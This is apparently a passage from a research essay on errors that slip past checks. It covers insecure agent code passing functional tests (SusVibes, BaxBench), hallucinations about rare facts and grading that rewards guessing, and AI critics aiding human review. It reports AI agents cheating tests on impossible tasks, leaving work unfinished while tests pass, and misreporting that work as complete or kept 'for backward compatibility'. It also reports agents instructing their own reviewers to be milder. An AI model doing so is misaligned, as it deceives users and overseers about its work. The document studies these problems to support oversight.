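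Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from real mistakes by human programmers. They collected fixes for security flaws in open-source projects. For each fix, they took the version of the code before it and removed the flawed feature. An AI agent then has to write the feature again from a description that doesn't mention the flaw. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another, based on the original fix, checks whether it is secure.

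In one task, the agent had to write the password check for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version passed the functional tests but replied immediately in those cases, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies.

With its best set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 57% of the 186 tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so roughly four in five of its working solutions were insecure. One model's rate can't show whether security is getting better or worse.

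Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, has run many newer models on an extended version of SusVibes. The figures below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. Each model worked inside a harness, the software that lets it read files and run commands. The Claude models used Claude Code, and the GPT models used Codex. If we treat the functional tests as the checker and the security tests as the ground truth, the fourth column counts the errors the checker missed.

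| Model | Works (% of tasks) | Works and is secure (% of tasks) | Works but is insecure (% of tasks) | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3 | 6.1 | 39.2 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 10.6 | 67.6 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7 | 14.5 | 59.2 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3 | 19.6 | 40.7 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 41.3 | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 43% |
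| GPT-5.5 | 62.6 | 22.4 | 40.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 20.1 | 47.5 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 48.0 | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code far more often than Claude Sonnet 4, but the share of working code that was secure hardly changed. Missed errors rose from about 39 to 68 per 100 tasks. Compagna wrote in *Agent Security League* (April 2026) that coding agents were getting better at writing code that works but not at writing secure code, which fits the results for these two models.

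This rise counts as displacement, and a project that merged every patch that passed its tests would have accepted many more insecure ones. But nothing here suggests that the newer model learned to hide flaws. The rise may come from sorting within a single program, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Many of the older model's patches failed the functional tests, and some of those probably also had security flaws, which became missed errors once a newer model fixed the obvious faults.

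Later models did better. The secure share of working code roughly tripled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, and missed errors fell from 68 to 50 per 100 tasks, though Fable 5.0 and Opus 5 had fewer. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) compares two OpenAI models in the same harness. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, working code rose by 14.5 points and secure working code by 14.0.

Missed errors, meaning patches that worked but were insecure, barely changed from Sol to Astra, going from 47.5 to 48.0 per 100 tasks, while patches that failed the functional tests fell from 32.4 to 17.9. The tests' false positive rate, the share of flawed patches that passed, therefore rose from 59% to 73%. Security, which these tests don't check, also improved, although those numbers alone look like sorting. If Astra's working patches had been insecure as often as Sol's, there would have been about 58 missed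 errors per 100 tasks instead of 48. The improvement in security roughly offset the extra flaws that came with more working code.

Spillover could explain this, but so could direct training on security. Developers have a commercial reason to train models to write secure code, and outsiders can't see how much of this training each model received. Successive models also differ in size, training data and other ways. The comparison is good evidence that test scores can rise without making security worse, but it is weak evidence about what caused the improvement in security.

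Haynes notes that about 42% of the working code from both Fable 5.1 and Astra was secure, though the models came from different companies and used different harnesses. He describes a rise from roughly 30% to roughly 42% in one generation, but the table shows a slightly smaller step because GPT-5.5 had already reached 36%. As an example of a flaw that functional tests miss, he gives a fix to the Vyper compiler that depended only on the order of two lines. Swapping them leaves every functional test passing but lets an attacker write outside the memory set aside for an array. Someone would have to review all 156 of Fable 5.1's working patches to find the 67 secure ones.

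### How much of the improvement is real?

The fixes in this benchmark are public, so a model may remember one from its training data instead of working out a secure fix. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes patches that reproduced long comments from the original fix word for word, or cited the official number of a flaw that the task did not mention. Of 182 confirmed cases of cheating, 137 involved this kind of recall. After Endor Labs removed such cases and corrected some scoring errors, the secure score for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

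The company's September scores also exclude the confirmed cases (38 for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for Astra). Undetected memory could still inflate the newest Claude scores, so the comparison between Sol and Astra is safer.

The harness can matter almost as much as the model. Compagna (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had a secure score of 19.0% in Claude Code, where a record number of runs hit the time limit. Endor Labs reported that the same model scored 29% in another harness, Cursor. That ten-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from Sol to Astra.

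Not every newer model improved. Zhao and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, which solved about two to three times as many tasks. To keep harder tasks from distorting the comparison, they looked only at tasks that all four models in their study had solved. On those tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. This drop would fit displacement by neglect, but it may be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 tasks, depending on the harness, and the set that all four models solved must be smaller still. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most secure model in one of the three harnesses.

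*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is older but covers more programming languages. It tests how well models write the server side of web applications, such as a calculator that users reach over the internet. The researchers combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, then ran functional tests and real attacks on the programs the models wrote. On average, the attacks broke into more than half of each model's working programs. In a small run described by *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), with no security reminder in the prompt, 17 of 26 working programs withstood the attacks. That rate is better, but the run used one popular framework, and Vero and colleagues had found that models do worse with less popular ones, so the two results don't establish a trend.

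Any such score also depends on which attacks are used. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) had AI models write new attacks for the same 28 applications, and these broke into more programs than the experts' attacks had. The researchers inspected all 71 new security tests and found only one unsound, although tests that overload a server were often unfair in both versions. A program that survives every known attack may still have flaws, so these studies probably undercount the missed errors. The undercount could be larger for newer models if they avoid the well-known flaws first.

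### Does care over security compete with making code work?

Zhao and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence on this question, whose answer determines the outcome in the multitask formula. Their ordinary prompt to Claude 4 Sonnet included a general reminder about security. In one variation, they asked the model to pick out the weaknesses relevant to each task from a list of known ones before writing the code. In another, they told it which weakness to avoid.

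| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Model identifies the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Prompting the agent to pay more attention to security slightly reduced functionality, as one would expect if the two compete. Some solutions that had been both correct and secure stopped working, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent focused on security and overlooked other requirements. But these changes are small, and the model had already been trained. Training can improve both, as it seems to have done for Astra, even if they compete within a single task.

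In the last row, nearly three quarters of the working solutions were insecure even though the prompt named the weakness. This also suggests that neglect is not the main problem. The agent apparently did not know how to avoid the flaw in that particular code. If so, more care wouldn't have helped much, and spillover would depend on training that improves the underlying skill, as happened with certificates in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task.

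### Research that looks better than it is

Tests can reveal security flaws, but much research has no comparable tests. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay about models that barely try on very hard-to-check tasks, Ryan Greenblatt also writes that, in his experience, AI models are improving faster at making their output *seem* good than at making it good, especially where checking is hard.

If this is literally true on a fixed set of tasks, it implies displacement. Suppose a reviewer approves all correct work and some incorrect work. Missed errors then equal approved outputs minus correct ones. If approvals rise from 60 to 80 out of 100 while correct outputs rise from 50 to 60, missed errors rise from 10 to 20, even though the work has improved.

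Greenblatt gives several examples, mostly from long projects he left Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 to do alone. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert some software so its tasks could be interrupted partway. It wrote new versions of most functions but never made the software use them. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its summary, Opus 4.5 described this as keeping the old versions "for backward compatibility". In another case, a script for setting up new computers failed with error messages, and the AI reported only that the job was done.

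When he asked the model directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. He often got honest answers this way, and he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and clearly intentional lie. One plain question could therefore expose these particular errors, but a user who believes the summary has no reason to ask.

Greenblatt tentatively blames training on hard-to-check tasks, which may have rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and not saying they had skipped them. That would be a version of the bluff in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, except that the models would pass off their work as finished rather than as correct. His account can't confirm this, because he doesn't compare any model before and after training, and he says it is often unclear whether a failure comes from bad incentives or a lack of ability.

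He often has a separate AI review the work, and finds that this helps. Reviews are reasonably accurate in simple cases, but he reports several recurring faults:

- An AI that launches its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that lead to a milder review.
- Reviewers often miss cheating unless someone tells them what sort to look for. Occasionally a misleading write-up persuades them even then.
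- A reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to real progress, because runs that cheat and exaggerate accomplish less but look better.

Reviews also seemed less reliable when a project had already used similar reviews to decide what to work on. So selecting work by a reviewer's approval can favour errors that the reviewer misses, even without training. Greenblatt estimates that he solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another by using prompts and checks tailored to them, and he doubts that a general-purpose method would have done as well.

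He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Those forecasts apply to tasks that are as difficult for future models as his were for current ones, and about as hard to check. He thinks similar problems are very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and no program can test the result, and he expects subtler versions on work that is easier to check. In effect, he predicts that developers will fix the errors people can notice and measure while the rest decline more slowly, which is what sorting would produce.

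This is one person's experience, mainly with two models from one company. He uses them in unusual ways, on very hard tasks with little supervision, and says that ordinary programming with a person closely involved should show far less of this. He also moved to different work around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't say with confidence whether it cheats more than Opus 4.5 or whether his new tasks just lead to more cheating. Because he didn't compare the models on a fixed set of tasks, his claim that appearance is improving faster than quality doesn't establish displacement. His experience is better evidence that such errors exist and get past capable reviewers than that training is making them more common.

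### Tasks that cannot be done

Impossible tasks avoid one of these difficulties. Any claim to have solved one must be false, so an evaluator doesn't need an expert to establish the ground truth. The two rates that Bowkis and colleagues cite come from coding tasks of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The first rate counts attempts to cheat and the second counts false statements, so they don't show which model is more honest.

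For another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, Greenblatt cites a cheating rate of about 20% when the prompt clearly told the model not to cheat. He describes this as similar to the rates for earlier models, although he assumes that Anthropic had been trying to lower it. The clear prohibition could account for much of the gap between this figure and the 45% for Opus 4.7, so the gap doesn't show that Mythos Preview is more honest. Showing a trend would require rates from the same tasks with the same instructions.

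Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison suggests why training on tests might encourage this behaviour. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a model that correctly reports that a task is impossible gets nothing, while a model that cheats gets the full reward whenever it passes. Even a cheat that rarely works therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest report. Developers could reward models for admitting failure, as some do for admitting ignorance, but too large a reward would presumably teach models to give up on tasks they could do, just as too large a reward for the answer "buggy" led the code models to label good functions buggy.

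These rates measure how often models cheat when there is no honest way to succeed. In ordinary work, most tasks can be done, and a model that can do the task has less to gain from cheating. How many such errors reach users depends on how often people ask for something the model can't do and how often a fake solution would pass their tests.

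## Are errors about rare facts caused by feedback or by thin data?

Some factual questions are impossible tasks too. If a minor official's date of birth appeared at most once in the training data, the model may be unable to answer correctly, and few raters will look up the date it gives. Errors about *rare facts* (facts that seldom appear in the training data) therefore seem to be the clearest case of errors accumulating where raters can't detect them.

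But models may also get these facts wrong because they have read so little about them, which would produce the same pattern without any rater. Testing models trained without human ratings could help distinguish the two explanations. If feedback caused the pattern, these models should do about as well on obscure subjects as on famous ones.

### The gap exists before any feedback

Researchers documented the gap between rare and common facts in 2023. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) credits Kandpal and colleagues with showing that whether a model memorises something depends heavily on how often that information appears in the training text. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy also rises with a subject's popularity. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a generated biography into short claims and computes the share that are correct. They also labelled the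 people in their test from very rare to very frequent. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reused those labels with a newer model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose claims about rare people were still substantially less accurate.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote about 18,000 questions for *Head-to-Tail*, covering films, books, academics and general topics. They ranked the subjects by popularity (films by the number of votes on IMDb, for example) and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The least popular group contained more than 99.9% of all films. When asked who wrote the 1996 novel *Choke*, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk instead of Stuart Woods. Palahniuk wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

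Models were prompted to answer "unsure" when they weren't confident. The table gives results for the most and least popular groups. The remaining answers were "unsure" or blank.

| Model | Popular: right | Popular: wrong | Obscure: right | Obscure: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 22.0% | 77.2% | 6.3% | 91.9% |
| Vicuna 13B (LLaMA 13B tuned to follow instructions) | 14.0% | 55.0% | 4.7% | 70.0% |
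| Falcon 40B | 16.2% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 46.6% |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B (Falcon 40B tuned to follow instructions) | 16.7% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4 | 40.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 15.9% |

LLaMA and Falcon are *base models*, which have only learned to imitate text, without raters scoring their answers. They still got less than a third as many questions right about obscure subjects as about popular ones, so feedback can't have created the gap.

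GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones, because it declined more of the questions about obscure subjects. When it did answer, it was wrong 46% of the time on obscure subjects and 37% of the time on popular ones. Its errors were therefore concentrated in rare facts if we count them per answer, but not if we count them per question.

In the two pairs in the table, instruction tuning also reduced wrong answers about obscure subjects. They fell by 22 points from LLaMA to Vicuna and by 12 points from Falcon to Falcon-Instruct, mostly because the tuned models answered "unsure" more often. In the smaller versions, wrong answers about these subjects fell by 5 points for Falcon and hardly changed for LLaMA. So this tuning didn't push errors towards rare facts. But the tuned models had learned from example answers and not from ratings, so the comparison is little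 evidence about the effects of RLHF.

Thin data seems to affect more than recall. Draetta and colleagues gave six small models the facts and asked them to write a text stating those facts. The models were almost always less certain when the subject was obscure, and their texts tended to differ more in meaning from the reference texts. The study's measures of quality didn't consistently agree, so the size of the effect on quality is unclear.

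### What a base model has to get wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a base model makes such errors. The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Many are about Einstein, but 200 are about people whose birthday appears exactly once. If so many people appear only once, there are probably many more who don't appear at all. Turing's method uses the share of statements about people who appear exactly once, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next birthday statement will be about someone new.

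Suppose people ask a base model for birthdays in the same proportions. About 20% of the questions will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates its training text will give a date, as the text does, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. Its error rate on birthdays will therefore be at least about 20%.

The exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

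error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, *E* is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With *s* at 20%, δ at zero and 100 million examples, the error rate must be at least 18%. With a million examples the guarantee drops to about 8%, and with 10,000 it disappears.

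The result depends on several conditions:

- *The facts follow no pattern.* Nobody can work out a birthday from other information. A model might guess an obscure Brazilian's first language correctly without having read about that person, and the theorem doesn't cover such facts.
- *The training text is free of errors and states each fact in only one way.* Real text is messier, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate.
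- *The questions resemble the training text.* People must ask about each subject about as often as the text mentions it.
- *The model is calibrated.* Roughly, this means that it gives answers it treats as likely about as often as such answers occur in the text. Ordinary pretraining pushes models towards this.

The bound strengthens one from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) notes that, under weaker assumptions, the error term in the earlier bound grows with the size of the training text until the bound guarantees nothing. An extra assumption about how likely the unseen facts are keeps that term small.

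These errors arise before any human checks the model's answers, so even perfect raters would start with a model that already makes them. More text about rare facts should help. *PretrainRL* (2026) reports that further ordinary training improved a model's factual knowledge, essentially by making rare facts more frequent in the text.

Later training can also remove the errors without adding any knowledge. A model that always answers "I don't know" never gives a false birthday, but it is badly calibrated, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's data showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Thin data therefore explains why these errors arise but not why they remain after later training.

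### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors about rare facts persist because of how models are graded. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even if its chance of being right is only 1 in 365. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

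They propose that each question should state a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than *t* likely to be right. If a model is 30% confident in an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average under ordinary grading. With *t* at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the same guess earns −0.4 on average and the model does better to decline. They want the major tests to adopt this rule, because a few specialised tests of honesty won't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

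This cause differs from the one rare facts seemed to illustrate. A test with an answer key detects every wrong answer, so its false positive rate is zero. Wrong answers persist because the test scores an honest "I don't know" just as low. Similarly, an unchecked bluff persisted in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment when it was rewarded more than an honest attempt. Users don't have the answer key, so they will miss many of the model's wrong guesses.

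Human raters can add to this pressure, since Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating more than factual errors did. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under common scoring rules and argue that developers train their models to do well under them, but they don't measure how much either kind of scoring changes a model.

### The same model before and after preference training

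Researchers could settle this question by testing one model on facts grouped by popularity, before and after preference training, and counting right, wrong and declined answers separately. Several studies come close, but each lacks part of this design.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 70B at different stages of its later training. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The fine-tuned model chose the better answers. At each stage, they asked for biographies of 183 people and counted the correct and wrong claims in each.

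| Version of Llama 2 70B | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned on people's answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Then trained on preferences | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Trained on preferences and factual accuracy instead | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |
| Meta's own chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

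Preference training added about eight wrong claims per biography, but it also made the biographies 22% longer. At the earlier error rate, the extra length alone would have added about six wrong claims, so most of the increase came from length and the rest from a higher error rate. On two other sets of factual questions, the number of wrong claims also rose, while the share of correct claims rose on one set and fell slightly on the other.

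Lin and colleagues attribute the increase to rewards that favour long and detailed answers. These rewards could do the most harm where the model knows least, because it can lengthen a famous person's biography with facts but would have to invent details for an obscure person. In their example of a name that is common in the data, Ji Sung, every version wrote a detailed and mostly correct biography. For Marianne McAndrew, whose name is rare, the version trained on preferences wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the version before it gave a relatively short answer. Displacement would produce this pattern, but two names can't establish it. The ratings also came from a model rather than from people. Meta's chat version did learn from human ratings and made the most errors, although Meta's other fine-tuning could account for much of that.

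An earlier experiment by the same team shows that accurate feedback can also increase errors. They trained a smaller Llama 2 to prefer biographies written with the help of a search tool over its own. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but the trained model made 34.9 wrong claims per biography, up from 22.0 in the base model. Lin and colleagues think the model learned to produce unfamiliar information, which it could do only by making it up. When the model wrote both answers in each pair and FActScore picked the better one, wrong claims fell to 20.7. A rater who correctly prefers the better-informed answer may therefore teach a model to make things up.

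Other rewards can have the opposite effect. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that more accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so models trained with DPO to prefer them learn to write much less. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that RLHF teaches models to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, which loses rare details they might have got right. This would reduce both correct and wrong claims, whereas preference training increased both in Lin and colleagues' study. Both effects could be real, because a reward for detail encourages more claims and a penalty for errors encourages fewer. If so, the effect of feedback training on rare facts depends on what the feedback rewards or penalizes.

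Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, made a clean comparison of models before and after training, but they rewarded only correctness, not approval. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, and removed from the tests any question about a fact that also appeared in training. Another model judged the answers, and in a sample of 200 it never accepted one that people rejected.

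| Test | Llama 3.1: before → after | OLMo 2: before → after | Qwen 2.5: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general questions) | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA (includes many obscure subjects) | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA (very hard questions) | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The gains on the first two tests are spillover, because the models received no feedback on the facts tested. They seem to have got better at recalling what they had already stored. Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions item. Of the questions a model first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 attempts, but only 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. Given 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually produce the answers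 that training brought out.

Some errors that look like missing knowledge are therefore failures of recall, which feedback can correct. But errors on SimpleQA survived training even though the checker could detect them, so raters' blind spots can't explain them. Yang and colleagues think correct answers were too rare for the reward to reinforce. However, the three tests differ in more than the popularity of their subjects, and the reward gave the models no reason to admit ignorance.

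Anyone with enough computing power could now run the missing comparison. *Tulu 3* (2024) comes with public copies of the same model after each stage of training, including copies from just before and just after DPO. A researcher could put Sun and colleagues' questions to both copies and ask each to write biographies of a few people from each popularity group. If wrong answers rose for obscure subjects but not for popular ones, that would support the idea that feedback shifts errors towards rare facts. If wrong answers fell for both, the gap between the groups would need another explanation.

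### How often current models guess

Newer tests separate ignorance from guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,000 questions on 42 topics from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct, including refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer.

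In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. No developer has complete data on every subject, so thin data alone can't explain a spread this wide. Changes between successive models also suggest that thin data isn't the only cause. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The rate fell by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. How often a model guesses seems to depend a good deal on what its developer rewards.

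The figure also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% was at high effort, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the model at 4% at medium effort.

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors. On the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. Its rate is still above 50%, because those 12 are more than half of the 21 it doesn't answer correctly. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%, but a model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question.

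The rate can even rise while the number of errors stays the same. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions wrongly and declines 30, which gives a rate of 25% (10 of 40). If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate is now 50% (10 of 20). Wrong answers per 100 questions is a better measure of how many errors reach users.

Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable either. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51%, though both it and OpenAI showed an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

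These results don't show whether human feedback contributed to the guessing. They come from comparing finished models, so they can't separate the effect of raters from the effects of graded tests or of deliberately training models to decline questions. They also don't group the questions by popularity or show whether people would notice the wrong answers.

Grading is starting to change. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same complaint as Kalai and colleagues. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its overall index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Under that formula, a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate raises its expected score with one more guess only if the guess is at least 59% likely to be right.

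### Errors that nobody looked up

Many missed errors are easy to detect. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year. Each answer looked like a real dissertation, but searching a library catalogue would have shown that all three were wrong.

Invented citations go unnoticed in the same way. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They could have discovered this by searching a legal database. The airline's lawyers did search and couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Reviewers have also accepted research papers that cite nonexistent articles. A reference is among the easiest claims to check, but a reader who trusts the author has little reason to check it.

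Errors made by human writers get past checkers like this too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) examines 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. In 200 of them, the mistake was in a word or a number, such as Washington State for Oregon State, or capital of 30 million yen for 35 million. Only four were errors of grammar. Newspapers may not bother to print corrections of grammar, so this contrast may be weaker than it looks. Still, the wrong names and figures got through a professional newsroom, though the journalists had not been trained with a reward model to hide them.

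The detection rate for such errors is the chance that someone checks, multiplied by the chance that a person who checks will notice the error. If readers check one citation in twenty and recognise every invented one they check, the detection rate is 5%. Checking every citation would raise it to 100%.

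## Whether AI-assisted checking brings missed errors back into view

AI can raise both the chance that an error is examined and the chance that it is noticed once examined. A program can check every citation in a document where a reader would have checked one in twenty, and a language model can point out a fault that the reader would have looked at without noticing. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that use such help to let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge on their own.

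Most of these methods rely on the principle that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained this principle in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). The results of Huang and colleagues' experiment fit it, since the specialists judged far more claims correctly once AI agents had gathered the evidence.

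### Critics that list possible faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to write criticisms of summaries. To test it, they had workers write summaries that each contained a flaw meant to be hard to notice, and record what the flaw was. Other workers then looked for flaws, either unaided or with eight of the model's criticisms. These workers found the planted flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with the criticisms, and took only slightly longer with them.

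Aided workers also made more invalid criticisms. The people who had written the summaries judged 73% of the unaided workers' criticisms valid and 71% of the aided workers', but aided workers made more criticisms overall. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models' summaries were harder to fault, but that the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster with size. However, the models could often detect that a summary was flawed but not write a criticism explaining why, and this gap did not clearly narrow as models grew. Models may therefore be able to detect some of the errors that people miss, but not report them.

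OpenAI later applied the same idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on faulty passages in an answer. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those rankings. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, even though those contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code.

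The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT's training data, choosing answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The critic therefore exposed missed errors in a real product's training data, and most of the tasks did not involve code.

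The gap between 6% and 24% probably arises both because CriticGPT chose which answers to review again and because its comments helped people see what was wrong with them. Some of the lower ratings may also be mistakes, because CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, but they also raised false alarms more often, though less often than CriticGPT did by itself. The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported, but longer lists contained more invented bugs as well as more real ones.

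McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings, because doing so would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. Burns and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels showed that models tend to learn this kind of consistent mistake.

### AI reviewers of research papers

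People now use AI critics on whole research papers, which are much longer than the summaries and programs in these experiments. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each error contradicted something that remained in the paper, so a careful reader could find it. Two AI models then reviewed the papers, with and without the figures. The table gives the share of errors they detected.

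| Planted error | Qwen2.5-VL, text only | Qwen2.5-VL, with figures | Pixtral-Large, text only | Pixtral-Large, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as "significantly outperforms (p = 0.08)" | 28% | 17% | 67% | 71% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 1% | 3% | 36% | 20% |
| Reversed trend, such as accuracy falling where the tables show it rising | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
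| All errors | 11% | 6% | 18% | 14% |
| All errors, when told to cross-check | 22% | 16% | 25% | 25% |

Across both models, the detection rate was 12.1% when they were asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when they were told to verify claims against the results, tables and figures. The models did much worse on wrong numbers and reversed trends than on invalid statistical claims, possibly because an invalid statistical claim is visible within one sentence, while finding the other two requires comparing two parts of the paper. The gain from the instruction fits Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers.

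Giving the models the papers' figures raised the scores they gave but lowered their detection rates. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had not received. The models gave papers average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, including papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates probably underestimate what current models can do. No human reviewers looked for the same errors, so the audit doesn't show whether people would have done better. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged whether each review caught them, although Alharbi rechecked 63 of those judgements and agreed with 92%.

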